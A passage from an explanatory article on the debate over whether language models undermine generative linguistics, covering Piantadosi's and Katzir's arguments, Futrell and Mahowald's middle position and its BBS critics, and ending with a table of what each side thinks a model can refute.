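Griffiths and colleagues are also cautious about the algorithmic level. Researchers have traced how a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The group of attention heads responsible breaks down after small changes in syntax, whereas a rule would still apply. But McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS suggest that some networks represent grammatical positions fairly regularly. McCoy is an author of both papers, and the 2025 paper places networks between implementing a symbol system and using no symbols. It calls for tests that differ more from the training data, closer study of the mechanisms, training on the kind of input children receive, and models that predict human behaviour in detail, including errors and reaction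 times.

### The dispute in linguistics

Linguists have argued about much the same inference since 2023, when Piantadosi posted the first version of his paper criticizing the generative tradition founded by Noam Chomsky. Generative linguists describe a language as a formal system of rules, and they use innate constraints to explain both how children learn grammar from limited evidence and why languages resemble each other. In the 2023 version, Piantadosi concluded that language models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" from generative linguists.

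Piantadosi's argument is that nobody built these constraints into language models, and the models learned almost all the key phenomena anyway. They also represent syntax and word meaning together, although generative linguists usually treat syntax as a separate system. He goes further and calls a trained model a theory of language. As an analogy, he describes a physicist who does not know whether gravity falls off with distance or with its square, and writes a formula that covers both:

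$$F(r, \alpha) = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \frac{1}{r^2}$$

If measurements give a value of α near 0, the second theory fits better, so fitting the parameter amounts to comparing theories. Training a language model similarly searches a vast space of possible theories, but it is much harder to tell from billions of parameters which theory the training selected.

The linguist Roni Katzir (2023) replied that models which learn so differently from people cannot be theories of people. He used a rule that John Ross described in 1967. For example, "The guest that Anna invited and that Paul complained about has left" is grammatical. Replacing "about" with "about the food" makes it ungrammatical, because "the guest" then fills a gap in only one of the two joined clauses. English-speaking children learn this rule, but ChatGPT preferred the ungrammatical sentence in a similar pair,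 and four language models had failed on the same rule in an earlier study. Katzir added that success by a later, larger model would change nothing, because the question is what a learner can learn from the amount of data a child gets.

Some of Katzir's other arguments have held up less well, including his claim that language models cannot distinguish unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, show why the probability of a whole sentence is a poor test of whether a model has learned grammar. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The first is about 64 times more likely because its words are more common. A fair comparison uses sentences that differ only in grammar, such as "The keys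 to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is", where GPT-2 reliably gives the correct verb a higher probability.

Another argument concerned sentences like "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". People often misread them at first but get them right with more time, which suggests that readers know the grammar but run short of memory. GPT-3.5 failed again when Katzir told it to think longer. But Katzir reported that GPT-4 could generally parse such sentences, and newer models often do better when they reason in writing before they answer.

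Katzir's strongest argument is about languages that do not exist. No known language has a word like "every" or "most" that works like the invented word "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" would mean that there are more boys than smokers. The idea itself is simple, and the verb "outnumber" expresses it. A network's success at learning English does not explain why no language has a word like "gleeb". There is some evidence that networks learn some kinds of language more easily than others. In a 2024 experiment, Kallini and colleagues found that artificially altered "impossible" versions of English were harder for networks to learn than English. But this falls far short of explaining the particular gaps in the world's languages.

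### The middle position and its critics

Some linguists accept part of the criticism. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, agrees with Piantadosi that evidence now counts against the claim that children hear too little to learn grammar. Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models do not replace linguistic theory but do overturn the common view that a learner generalises well only if it can consider few hypotheses. Very large networks could memorise their training data, yet often generalise better than smaller ones. In an experiment they cite, Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on text in which every verb came right next to its subject. The networks still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are", though nothing in the training text showed that a verb agrees with a subject further away.

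The article appeared with 25 commentaries, some sharply critical. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that formal theory still explains the character of human languages and how children learn them better than the models do. Resnik, in *Are language models models?*, assesses the models at each of Marr's levels and concludes that they are useful tools but not models of cognition. Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), takes the opposite view, arguing that judging the models by how well they fit one theory of language is unscientific.

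In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that a system that learns from strings of words is not thereby limited to representing strings. People learn from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. Futrell and Mahowald also say that the models' success is not evidence against innate biases. They take it to show that these biases may be soft preferences, many of them useful beyond language, rather than the strict limits on possible grammars that generative linguists often expected.

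The disagreement with Resnik is about the algorithmic level. Futrell and Mahowald expect brains and networks to find similar solutions, because a hard problem with many constraints has few good ones. In vision, for example, networks trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors like those in the brain. Resnik doubts that this carries over to language, and points out that sharks and dolphins find prey in different ways, sharks by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that scientists who study dolphins would still learn a lot from sharks. This reply supports studying the models, but it does not show that they work like people. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) adds that there is no agreed standard for when a language model successfully matches the brain.

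Futrell and Mahowald also differ from McCoy over which tradition deserves the credit. McCoy's commentary, *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), argues that generative theories and language models are compatible, and that the models may have learned the formal structures those theories describe. Futrell and Mahowald call this an exciting hypothesis to test, but for now they give more credit to the researchers who always expected learning from patterns of use to work.

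### What each side thinks a model can refute

| | What a successful model refutes | What it leaves standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Piantadosi | That learners need innate grammatical constraints, and that hierarchy must be built in | Some questions about why languages are as they are |
| Katzir | At most, that nobody could learn grammar from any amount of text, which linguists need not claim | The innate biases that linguists propose for people |
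| Futrell and Mahowald | That learners need strict limits specific to language | Linguistic theory, and softer innate biases |
| Griffiths and colleagues | That compositional and productive behaviour is evidence of symbolic mental processes | Symbolic descriptions of the problem that minds solve |

Piantadosi and Katzir disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because both treat learning from a child's amount of data as an important test. The BabyLM results favour Piantadosi on average, but a network could score 0.85 over many constructions and still fail completely on a rare one like Ross's. An experimenter could train networks on 10 million words and test only such rare rules. If networks of many designs failed where children succeed, that would be good evidence that children have something the networks lack, perhaps innate grammar or the help of adults who talk to them about a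 shared world.
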